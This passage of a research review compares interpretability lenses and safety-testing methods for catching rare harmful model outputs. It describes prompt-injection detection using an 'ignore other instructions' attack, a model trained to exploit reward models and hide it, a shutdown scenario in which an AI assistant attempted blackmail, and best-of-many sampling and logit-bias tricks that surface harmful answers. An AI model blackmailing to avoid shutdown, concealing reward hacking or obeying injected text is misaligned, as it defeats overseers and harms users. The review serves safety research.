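A lens that fits the tail badly may still be good enough for researchers' tasks. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested their lenses on three tasks from earlier papers: detecting attacks on a model, choosing where to intervene in its computation, and finding the components that contribute to toxic language. The top-k lens matched the alternatives in some tests and produced different, though not always worse, results in others.

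Pettyjohn and colleagues compared four lenses: two low-rank lenses trained with top-k and top-k+IS, a full-rank tuned lens trained on the full KL as the reference, and the logit lens as a low-compute baseline. The reference differs from the top-k lens in both rank and objective, so either could cause a gap between them. The top-k and top-k+IS lenses have the same rank, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the objective. On LLaMA-3-8B, both use a head of 512 tokens, and top-k+IS adds 1,024 draws from the tail. They report no top-k results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

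### Detecting prompt injections

A prompt injection is text that an attacker slips into a model's input to override its instructions. To catch such attacks on multiple-choice questions, Belrose and colleagues recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each answer option at every layer. They then passed this trajectory to an outlier detector fitted only to clean prompts. Their attack was a line telling the model to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. On Pythia 12B, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks.

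Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on those nine tasks and a tenth, with up to 1,000 examples per task on the two smaller models. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure the chance that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The "easy" tasks are the five from the original study.

| Lens | GPT-2, easy tasks | GPT-2, all ten | LLaMA-3-8B, easy tasks | LLaMA-3-8B, all ten |
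|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.998 | 0.836 | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| Top-k+IS | 0.997 | 0.834 | 0.997 | 0.893 |
| Full-rank reference | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.898 |
| Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.995 | 0.920 |

Truncation and training both made almost no difference here. The untrained logit lens has the best ten-task average on LLaMA-3-8B, so the test can't separate good lenses from bad ones on these models. On the 70-billion-parameter model, though, top-k+IS beat the logit lens on some of the harder tasks, such as ARC-Easy's science questions (0.80 to 0.68).

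The detector's design also makes it less sensitive to errors in the probabilities a lens gives unlikely tokens. It looks up the answer tokens directly, whatever their rank, so it has no display cutoff. It then standardizes every feature and compares each trajectory with clean trajectories read through the same lens. If a lens gives an answer a tenth of the correct probability on every prompt, that answer's log-probability shifts by the same amount each time, and standardizing removes the shift.

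On LLaMA-3-8B, the attack switched the model's answer to the planted option in 93% of examples on the median task. A detector can do well on an attack that works this often and still miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers.

Pettyjohn and colleagues used the same recordings to compute prediction depth, the layer after which a lens's top token stops changing. On LLaMA-3-8B, the reference's top token stopped changing an average of four to five layers earlier than the low-rank lenses' did. The lag appeared with both top-k and top-k+IS, so truncation alone doesn't explain it.

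Near-perfect scores on the easy tasks also don't carry over to harder attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five detectors on instructions hidden in documents such as support tickets and meeting notes. One detector looked for attack-related concepts with the Jacobian lens, which decodes activations without a trained translator. It scored 0.811 on a Qwen model and 0.711 on a Gemma model. On the attacks that Gemma followed, it scored 0.519, barely better than guessing, while a detector based on attention patterns scored 0.887. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant attacks leave a stronger trace of attack-related concepts and are also easier for the model to reject. They didn't compare lenses with and without truncation, so the low score can't be attributed to truncation.

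### Choosing a layer for memory injection

Language models sometimes fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-2 could place the Great Barrier Reef off Australia when the prompt named the reef, but did worse when the prompt only described it as the world's largest coral reef system. Adding the reef's name to the model's activations raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. How well such injections worked depended on their layer and strength.

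Pettyjohn and colleagues build the injected memory from a pair of prompts, one that names the subject (explicit) and one that only describes it (implicit). The memory is the difference between the two hidden states at a given layer, and they add it to the implicit prompt's computation after multiplying it by a strength τ. The lens has no part in the injection itself. Its only job is to pick the layer ℓ with the largest value of

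Δ_ℓ = P_lens(answer | h_explicit) − P_lens(answer | h_implicit)

where h_explicit and h_implicit are the two hidden states at that layer. To score the choice, they inject at the chosen layer and compute the share of the possible gain that it captures:

share of gain = (E_ℓ − P₀) / (E_best − P₀)

Here P₀ is the model's probability of the right answer without an injection, E_ℓ is the probability after injecting at layer ℓ, and E_best is the probability after injecting at the best layer. The results below are for LLaMA-3-8B on 200 questions from the 2WikiMultiHop dataset, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

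| Lens | Chosen layer | Share of gain, τ = 2 | Share of gain, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 31 | 82% | 34% |
| Top-k+IS | 19 | 100% | 61% |
| Full-rank reference | 22 | 77% | 59% |
| Logit lens | 31 | 82% | 34% |

At the strong setting, injecting at the best layer raised the average probability of the right answer from 1.3% to 8.3%. The layer chosen with the top-k lens raised it to about 3.7%, and the layer chosen with the top-k+IS lens raised it to about 5.5%. The top-k choice was the last layer, so a researcher could have done equally well by always injecting there, without a lens. Injecting at the last layer was also more disruptive. At τ = 4, it changed the model's most likely next token in 95% of examples, compared with 83% at layer 19.

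However, the gap depends on the injection strength. At τ = 1 the last layer is the best choice, and at τ = 2 the top-k lens beats the reference. Pettyjohn and colleagues say that trained lenses have an advantage in this task only at excessive injection strengths.

They also retrained each 8B lens with two more random seeds. With the top-k+IS lens, the selected layer was always 18 or 19, and the lens captured 61% to 75% of the gain at τ = 4. With the top-k lens, the selected layer was the last one for two seeds and layer 10 for the third, where the lens captured only 20% of the gain. The selection was also unstable with the reference lens, which was trained on the full vocabulary. Its selected layers were 22, 24 and 31, the last layer.

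Of the three applications, this one comes closest to reading an unlikely token, because the right answer starts with an average probability of about 1%. Pettyjohn and colleagues say the layer picked using the top-k lens is consistent with an objective that concentrates on the head. But they don't report how often the answer fell outside the 512-token head during training or testing, so the cause is still a guess. On GPT-2, with easier handwritten questions, both low-rank lenses and the reference gave the same layer.

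### Counting toxic words

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Pettyjohn's *Mind Your Manners* introduced a way to find the heads that contribute toxic words. The method decodes each head's output with a lens, takes the 50 most likely tokens and counts how many are in a dictionary of toxic words. For the prompt "I don't like you because you are", the matches included "obnoxious" and "lazy".

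This method has a cutoff separate from any used in training the lens. It counts each listed word in the top fifty once, whatever its rank, and ignores words ranked lower. The top-fifty cutoff applies to all four lenses, so comparing them can reveal only the effect of the training cutoff. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran the count on 200 toxic prompts, reading each head at the prompt's last token.

| Model | Lens | Toxic tokens flagged | Strongest head | Share held by top five heads |
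|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Top-k | 16,582 | Layer 11, head 3 | 32% |
| GPT-2 | Top-k+IS | 23,858 | Layer 8, head 2 | 30% |
| GPT-2 | Full-rank reference | 13,586 | Layer 11, head 3 | 36% |
| GPT-2 | Logit lens | 38,753 | Layer 8, head 2 | 29% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Top-k | 24,641 | Layer 23, head 24 | 20% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Top-k+IS | 9,395 | Layer 23, head 24 | 35% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Full-rank reference | 62,121 | Layer 23, head 24 | 19% |
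| LLaMA-3-8B | Logit lens | 94,077 | Layer 23, head 24 | 16% |

The top-k lens flags 30% fewer toxic words than the top-k+IS lens on GPT-2 but 2.6 times as many on LLaMA-3-8B, so hiding toxic words can't be the only effect of truncated training.

The reference doesn't settle which count is right. On GPT-2, the top-k total is much closer to the reference total than the top-k+IS total is, and the top-k lens also agrees with the reference on the strongest head. The top-k total is also closer on LLaMA-3-8B, but the reference is a poor basis for comparison there because its translators read the hidden state entering each layer, half a block away from the attention outputs that the other trained lenses read. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean good detection, since nobody has established how many toxic tokens each head contributes. Pettyjohn's original study ran 500 non-toxic prompts alongside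 500 toxic ones, but the newer totals come only from toxic prompts, so they can't be used to estimate how many words each lens would flag on harmless text.

Much of the 8B disagreement comes from the early layers. The second half of the network has 167 times as many flagged tokens as the first half with top-k+IS, but only 2.5 times as many with top-k. These ratios imply roughly 56 flagged tokens in the first 16 layers for top-k+IS and about 7,000 for top-k.

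Those 7,000 could be false alarms. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) compared what different lenses show in early layers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Most of the logit lens's early predictions were tokens outside the thousand most common, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to poor decoding. Very common tokens such as "the" aren't in a toxic dictionary, but some rarer ones are. A top-k lens that stays close to the logit lens in early layers would therefore pick up toxic words as noise. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit GPT-2, where the ratio between the two halves is 1.8 for both lenses.

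The choice of lens also affects how concentrated the toxicity appears. Across three training seeds on LLaMA-3-8B, the top five heads held 31% to 35% of the flagged tokens with top-k+IS and 11% to 20% with top-k. The three trained lenses ranked the same head first with every seed, so a researcher could use any of them to find the worst head in this model. But each lens ranked the remaining heads differently. The top-k and top-k+IS lenses shared three of their top five heads, and the rank correlation between their full lists was 0.41.

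### Switching off the flagged heads

To check whether the flagged heads matter, Pettyjohn and colleagues intervened on LLaMA-3-8B in two ways. Zero-ablation sets the output of the 15 highest-scoring heads to zero. Soft subtraction removes part of a "toxic direction" from the attention output of every layer that contains one of those heads. They derived this direction from the unembedding and used it with every lens, so the lenses differ only in which heads they select. The classifier Toxic-BERT then scored the model's greedy answers to 100 toxic prompts. The table also gives the model's perplexity on ordinary text after soft subtraction, where higher values mean worse predictions. Perplexity was 9.66 before any intervention.

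| Heads chosen by | Toxicity change, zero-ablation | Toxicity change, soft subtraction | Perplexity, soft subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | +0.4% | −27.8% | 12.7 |
| Top-k+IS | −16.7% | −17.6% | 11.8 |
| Full-rank reference | −0.8% | −23.3% | 11.9 |
| Logit lens | −7.3% | −17.7% | 11.5 |
| Random choice | +5.2% | not reported | not reported |

Of the two low-rank lenses, top-k chose heads that were useless targets for zero-ablation but the best targets for soft subtraction, while top-k+IS chose heads that worked about equally well for both. The reference, which uses no truncation, did almost as badly as top-k under zero-ablation, so top-k's poor result there shouldn't be attributed to truncation.

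The soft-subtraction results don't clearly favor top-k either. The top-k heads gave the largest drop in toxicity but also the largest rise in perplexity, so part of the drop may just reflect a heavier intervention. The number of layers affected ranged from 7 to 11 depending on the lens. Each lens figure also comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues regard differences of a few points as noise. The 17-point gap under zero-ablation is bigger than that, but they didn't repeat the comparison with other seeds.

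The paper also applied the top-k+IS lens to other parts of LLaMA-3-8B. Of the six component types tested, the outputs of the MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer, had the weakest detected toxicity. Yet modifying them reduced toxicity by 34%, the most of any type and about three times as much as the original method for attention heads. Across the six types, detected toxicity and the effect of intervening had a rank correlation of −0.43, though six points are too few to establish a trend. Still, the MLP result shows that a component can strongly affect toxic output even when few toxic words reach its top 50. Toxic words may have ranked just below the cutoff, or the MLPs may act indirectly by changing what later layers compute. A count of toxic words over the full vocabulary would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

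### A direct test of blindness to rare tokens

Across the three applications, truncated training changed the layer chosen for injection and the toxic-word counts, but not the attack-detection scores or the strongest head in LLaMA-3-8B. Its errors had no consistent direction, and on several measures the top-k lens was closer to the reference than the top-k+IS lens. It remains unclear whether truncation hides rare harmful tokens, because none of these experiments sorted harmful tokens by probability.

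The word list also favours openly offensive vocabulary, so it would miss dangerous instructions written in ordinary words. *DANGERLENS* (2026) avoids this by replacing the list with blinded judgments of each token's relevance and harmful role. But it keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, a tighter cutoff than the toxicity count uses.

In the closest published experiment, which used the harmless token "the", Gupta and colleagues retrained a tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B after cutting that token's weight in the loss by a factor of 1,000. The token was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. So a lens can decode a token well with little direct training on it, presumably because what it learns from other tokens carries over. However, "the" is common and easy to predict, so the result may not extend to a token to which the model rarely assigns high probability.

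A direct test would start by training three lenses of the same rank, one each on the full KL, top-k and top-k+IS, with several seeds each. GPT-2 is small enough for this, provided the head is well below 769 tokens, since the probabilities of that many tokens are generally enough to reconstruct the rest of its distribution. The experimenter would collect contexts in which the model gives a harmful token probabilities ranging from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million, which can be computed exactly by running the model once on each context. They would pair each harmful token with a harmless one that has a similar probability and a similar frequency in ordinary text, to separate the effect of rarity from that of harmfulness.

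The main measurement would be the error log( P_lens(v) / P(v) ) for each such token v in the last few layers, where a good lens should come close to the model's output. If truncation causes the lens to miss these tokens, the top-k lens's errors should jump for tokens ranked below k, and the rank where the jump occurs should change with k. If the errors instead grow smoothly in all three lenses as tokens get rarer, the more likely cause is the low weight that KL divergence gives to rare tokens.

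The experimenter could then set each lens's alarm threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on harmless contexts, and compare how many harmful contexts each lens detects at each probability level. With 1,000 contexts per level, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Repeating the count with only the top 10 or top 50 tokens visible would separately measure how many detections are lost to a display cutoff.

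Middle layers need a different test, because the model's final output isn't necessarily the right answer there. One option is to use a model with a planted secret, because the investigator knows the secret in advance and can easily check whether a lens finds it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studies a model fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The logit lens often assigned the word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of model to test auditing methods, including the logit lens.

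Such a model would be a hard case for a top-k lens, since a word the model never says probably lies outside the head at most positions. But training on the full KL might not help, because the final output also gives the word a low probability, and a lens trained to match it on these conversations could learn to suppress the word too. The comparison should therefore include the logit lens. If the word shows up in the logit lens but in none of the three trained lenses, the problem is training lenses to predict the output, with or without truncation.

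## Tools that show only the top tokens

Some tools score every token in the vocabulary but show the analyst only a short list. A count of toxic words in a lens's top 50 tokens, for example, uses only such a list. The omitted scores already exist or take little work to compute, but the analyst usually has to know which token to look up.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to a model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to make these graphs and applied to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

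A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. One responds to the word "digital", and another promotes words that start with D.

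To study a particular prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features, freeze the attention patterns and normalization at their original values, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The resulting model gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt, so this step loses no information about unlikely tokens.

Freezing those parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The contribution of a source s to a target t is then

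A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct paths between the two. The program builds the graph backwards. It starts from one or more output tokens, computes how much each active feature and each prompt token contributed to their logits, and then repeats the calculation for the features. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph leads back from "DAG" to features that promote each of its letters in the right position, and from there to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

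### Which output tokens get a node

Ameisen and colleagues create output nodes in their graph only for the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. They say they chose this threshold arbitrarily and that fewer than three tokens are enough in the cases they study. In the acronym example, "DAG" has a probability of 0.992, so it is the only output node.

The model described earlier almost always refuses a dangerous request with a reply starting with "I". With a probability of 0.0001, it instead starts with "Sure" and complies. If "I" has a probability of 0.97, "I" gets the only output node and "Sure" is left out.

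A flatter distribution would rarely give "Sure" a node. "Sure" would have to be among the ten most likely tokens, and the tokens above it would have to total less than 95%. More than 5% of the probability would then be left for "Sure" and tokens no likelier than it, and it would take more than 500 such tokens to fill that share. The limit of ten can also exclude much likelier tokens. If eleven tokens are equally likely, one of them gets no node despite having a probability of 9%.

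The open-source implementation *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule by default. Its documentation lists the limits as a maximum of 10 tokens and a cumulative probability of 0.95, and users can change both. But if "Sure" ranks 300th, raising the limits to include it takes 300 output nodes.

Even then, the features behind "Sure" might not survive the next step. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the program prunes it by scoring how much each node i influences the output:

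influence(i) = Σ P(t) · B(t, i), summed over the output nodes t

B(t, i) is the share of token t's input that flows through node i, directly or by way of other nodes. By default, the program keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence.

The program weights each output token by its probability, so features that matter only to "Sure" get very low scores. A feature that carries 30% of the input to "Sure" scores 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003. One that carries 1% of the input to "I" scores 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097, over 300 times as much. The program scores edges with the same weights, so the edges into "Sure" are also early candidates for removal. An analyst could add the harmful token to the graph and still lose the features and edges that explain it.

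Making "Sure" the only target solves this problem. Every score then contains the same factor of 0.0001, which cancels when the program divides by the total. Pruning therefore keeps the same nodes as it would if the token had the same inputs but a probability of 0.9.

### What a graph of an unlikely token explains

Hanna and colleagues' library also lets users trace back from any function of the logits, such as the difference between two tokens. That is probably the better target here, because

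log( P(Sure) / P(I) ) = z_Sure − z_I

where z is a token's logit. Some of the features that raise the logit of "Sure" may raise that of "I" just as much. They cancel in the difference, leaving the features that favour one opening over the other.

It is unclear how accurate such a graph would be. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their method on prompts where the model predicted the right token. They also checked the influence scores on 20 prompts by switching off each feature and measuring the KL divergence from the original output, a measure that gives rare tokens almost no weight. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of the output distribution. If the tail depends on more of the network, a graph that explains the likely tokens well could explain the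 unlikely ones poorly.

Ameisen and colleagues describe limitations of their graphs that are a particular problem for rare harmful tokens. The graphs show only active features, so if a harmful answer is unlikely because other features have switched off the one that would promote it, that feature won't appear unless the analyst already suspects it and adds it. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one position to another.

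The transcoder also reproduces unusual prompts badly. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were correction terms with no interpretation, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. A safety tester looking for rare failures is likely to use many prompts like this.

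An analyst who names a target also has to pick a single token. No single token stands out in the earlier harmful completion made of twenty ordinary words, so the analyst would need to know the text in advance and make a separate graph for each position.

### The Jacobian lens

Like other lenses, the Jacobian lens scores every token from a model's hidden state, but it needs no training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model could put into words, even if it isn't about to say them.

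They start by measuring how a small change to the hidden state at one layer would change the final hidden state, at the same position and at every later one. They average these effects over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

The result is one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding, W_U:

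lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ · h ) )

This calculation doesn't depend on a list of likely tokens, so the lens has no training cutoff. But a score of 0.2 for "orange" means that hidden states like this one tend, across many contexts, to push the model towards outputting "orange" now or later, not that the model has a 20% chance of outputting it next. Gurnee and colleagues find that the tuned lens, by contrast, tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the eventual output.

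Researchers usually read only the top-ranked tokens, and how many they read varies by experiment. Most of the experiments below use Claude Sonnet 4.5 or models with planted flaws.

| What they looked for | What they read |
|---|---|
| A concept the model was told to think about | Top token |
| Signs of failure when told not to think of something | Top 5 |
| Deceptive intent in a model that cheats on coding tasks | Top 10 |
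| Words suggesting that the model recognized a test | Top 20 |
| Traces of a hidden objective | Top 25 |
| Intermediate results in mental arithmetic | Ranks of named numbers |
| Objections to an answer the researchers had forced on the model | Probability of "BUT", alone and summed with similar words |

Words from one topic can fill these lists and displace others. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 in at least one of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any time, but when they came from a single category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. When a list switched from animals to colours, colours dominated after a single colour word. A harmful concept might likewise drop off a short list because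 the conversation is mostly about something else.

Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings in this experiment don't depend on the exact cutoff. They also use a method that rebuilds the hidden state from a small number of token directions. This usually gives a less repetitive list than ranking tokens by score, so near-synonyms should take up fewer places on it.

### Internal words that never reach the output

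A short list of top tokens from inside the model can also reveal content missing from the output. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, it changed to "edly", the rest of the word. The sampled text would contain only the sentence about the painting, with no mention of citrus.

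A more relevant example for safety is a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it does so. Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the model's answers to ordinary requests such as "What is 17 times 23?". The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the top 25, but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective. Most of the list consisted of ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", so a much shorter list might have missed "reward" and "bias". Neither word showed up with the logit lens in the same model, although that lens had often revealed the secret word in the word-guessing model described earlier.

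Gurnee and colleagues also tested a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 sampled answers. When the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the scenario was a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

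The 180 clean answers alone are compatible with an average blackmail rate of up to about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. The 7% figure doesn't narrow that range, because it comes from an altered model. The word "leverage" could reflect the model's understanding of the emails rather than an intention to act on them. The lens therefore gave a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail.

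In the hidden-objective test, Gurnee and colleagues knew what the model had been trained to do, so they knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out of many lists, one for each layer and position, and some lists make no sense to a human reader. The basic lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not show up in the lens, and they don't consider monitoring the lens sufficient on its own.

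### Activation probes

An activation probe, usually a small classifier, detects one concept from a model's hidden state without ranking tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues note that a probe requires labelled examples for each concept, whereas a lens covers the whole vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues can also use the Jacobian lens as a probe by reading only the score for one chosen token.

A probe has no display cutoff, but it can still miss an unlikely completion. In the "Sure" example, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in the 9,999 runs that begin with "I" and the one that begins with "Sure", because the program picks the token afterwards. A probe at that position therefore gives the same score every time, which helps only if the score is higher for prompts with a higher chance of compliance. The hidden states differ after the first token, but to probe the state after "Sure",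 the tester has to sample that token or insert it by hand.

Testing whether a probe can do this would require prompts with known query risks, ranging from perhaps 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, to check whether the probe's score rises with the risk. High accuracy at telling harmful text from harmless text wouldn't be enough to settle the question. If the score does rise with the risk, the hidden state could also help guide sampling towards rare completions.

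### Interfaces that return a few probabilities

Lenses, probes and attribution graphs need access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models often don't have. Some services instead return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

Such a list puts an upper limit on the probability of any token it omits. Suppose it contains five tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.015, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.002. No other token can have a probability above 0.002, and all the others together have 0.004. That rules out a common failure at this position, but "Sure" could still have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Over a million queries, the first probability would lead to about a thousand harmful answers and the second probably to none.

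Some interface features would let a tester get around this. If a service scores user-supplied text, the tester can submit a harmful completion and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. If the service lets users add a bias to a token's logit and reports the probabilities after the change, the tester can raise "Sure" until it appears in the list. Adding b to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. A probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.69, and dividing the new odds by 22,000 recovers the original odds. This method would not work if the service reported probabilities from before the bias.

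### Looking past the list

If the full distribution is available, the simplest remedy is to look up the harmful token's probability and rank, which takes no extra runs of the model. For an output distribution, the probability is more useful than the rank because it translates directly into an expected number of failures. The Jacobian lens's scores aren't probabilities that the model will output a token, so the rank or a comparison with harmless prompts is easier to interpret there.

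Looking up one token misses harm that is spread over many. The analyst can instead add up the probabilities of a whole set S:

P(S) = Σ P(v), summed over every token v in S

If 200 harmful tokens each have a probability of 0.00001, their total probability is 0.002, or 1 in 500, although probably none of them would appear in a short list of top tokens. Someone still has to choose which tokens to count, and many of them will have innocent uses. For example, a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process would raise the total.

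Comparing two models can reduce the need to know the words in advance. For each token v, the analyst computes

log( P_new(v) / P_old(v) )

and looks for the largest increases. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, neither model is likely to show the token in its top ten, but the log ratio is 6.9, as large as for a token that goes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Ratios between tiny probabilities can also be large for harmless reasons, so the analyst would need to look for increases that recur across many prompts.

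Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison with the Jacobian lens. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The training also made it more honest when nobody interrupted, lowering its dishonesty score on one test from 0.25 to 0.07. To find out why, they looked for tokens that had become more prominent in the lens and kept those related to ethics and reflection. Removing the directions for 176 of these tokens raised the score to 0.22, so they had found tokens that mattered to the behaviour. Their published lists still have a cutoff, because they rank tokens by how much more often each reached the top 25. A token that rose from rank 40,000 to rank 100 would not have counted.

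## Safety tests that use greedy or truncated decoding

Tests that grade a model's answers can also miss unlikely outputs, especially when the tester sends each harmful request once and grades a single greedy answer. To measure how much such a test misses, Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. One is for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

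They sent every request to five safety-tuned models and compared the greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, values above 1 spread it more evenly, and a value of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
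|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the greedy test found one request out of 313 that led to a harmful answer, and repeated sampling found about 56. A small language model fine-tuned for the task scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 and above as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then gave general steps for doing it.

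The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it answered more. All five are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading models.

### Why 74% is not a failure rate

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. By the aggregate risk formula, a request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column, and one with a risk of 1 in 2,000 has over a 99% chance. A request that fails once in 2,000 tries therefore counts about the same as one that fails half the time. If all 313 requests had a risk of 1.35 in 10,000, the expected score would be 74%, although only about one answer in 7,400 would be harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise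 warns that its own best-of-100 scores don't estimate the failure probability of a single answer.

The risk from a single request is also uncertain. If 10 of 10,000 sampled answers to a request are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers is about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

Judge errors accumulate the same way real failures do. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 answers to each request, 63% of the requests would have at least one flag. An error rate of 1 in 50,000 would produce a score of 18%, about the same as Olmo-3-7B's. Without a human check of the flagged answers, judge errors could not be ruled out as the only cause of Olmo-3-7B's score.

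Judge errors are less able to explain the other models' scores. If the judge erred equally often on every model, Olmo's score would mean that at most about 18% of safe requests were falsely flagged, and at least 68% of the requests would still have drawn a real harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. But error rates may differ between models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes incoherent answers that can score highly because they contain words from the request and no refusal, and some models probably produce more of these than others.

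Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, had people check 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had scored at 0.5 or higher. The human graders confirmed 59% of the flags on greedy answers, and 54% of the flags on answers that were the only one flagged among a request's many samples. So nearly half of the flags that matter most in a best-of-many score were wrong. Angell and colleagues' stricter threshold should reduce such errors, but the human check doesn't show by how much.

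### Greedy decoding or too few answers?

The two columns in Angell and colleagues' table differ in both decoding method and number of answers. Beyer and colleagues provide a way to separate the two. They sent 100 harmful requests, again without jailbreaks, to four models and counted the requests that produced at least one answer above the judge's threshold of 0.5. The samples in this table were drawn at temperature 1.

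| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

One random sample finds about as many failures as one greedy answer. Across Beyer and colleagues' experiments, including those with jailbreaks, the success rates were 16.4% for greedy answers and 14.1% for single samples, a difference that was not statistically significant. Greedy tests therefore miss failures mostly because testers read only one answer, and repeating the greedy test doesn't fix that.

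The rate of harmful answers also depends on the requests and threshold used, so percentages from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful greedy answers to 16% of the requests here but to only 1.6% in Angell and colleagues' test, which used different requests and a higher threshold.

Beyer and colleagues mainly study robustness testing, in which researchers search for prompts that break a model's safety training. Such searches typically use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, then test it with one greedy answer. Sampling many answers instead raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. It also reversed the ranking of two models under one attack. With one answer, Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 32%, but with 50 answers Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%. The reversal remained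 after they corrected for the judge's false positives.

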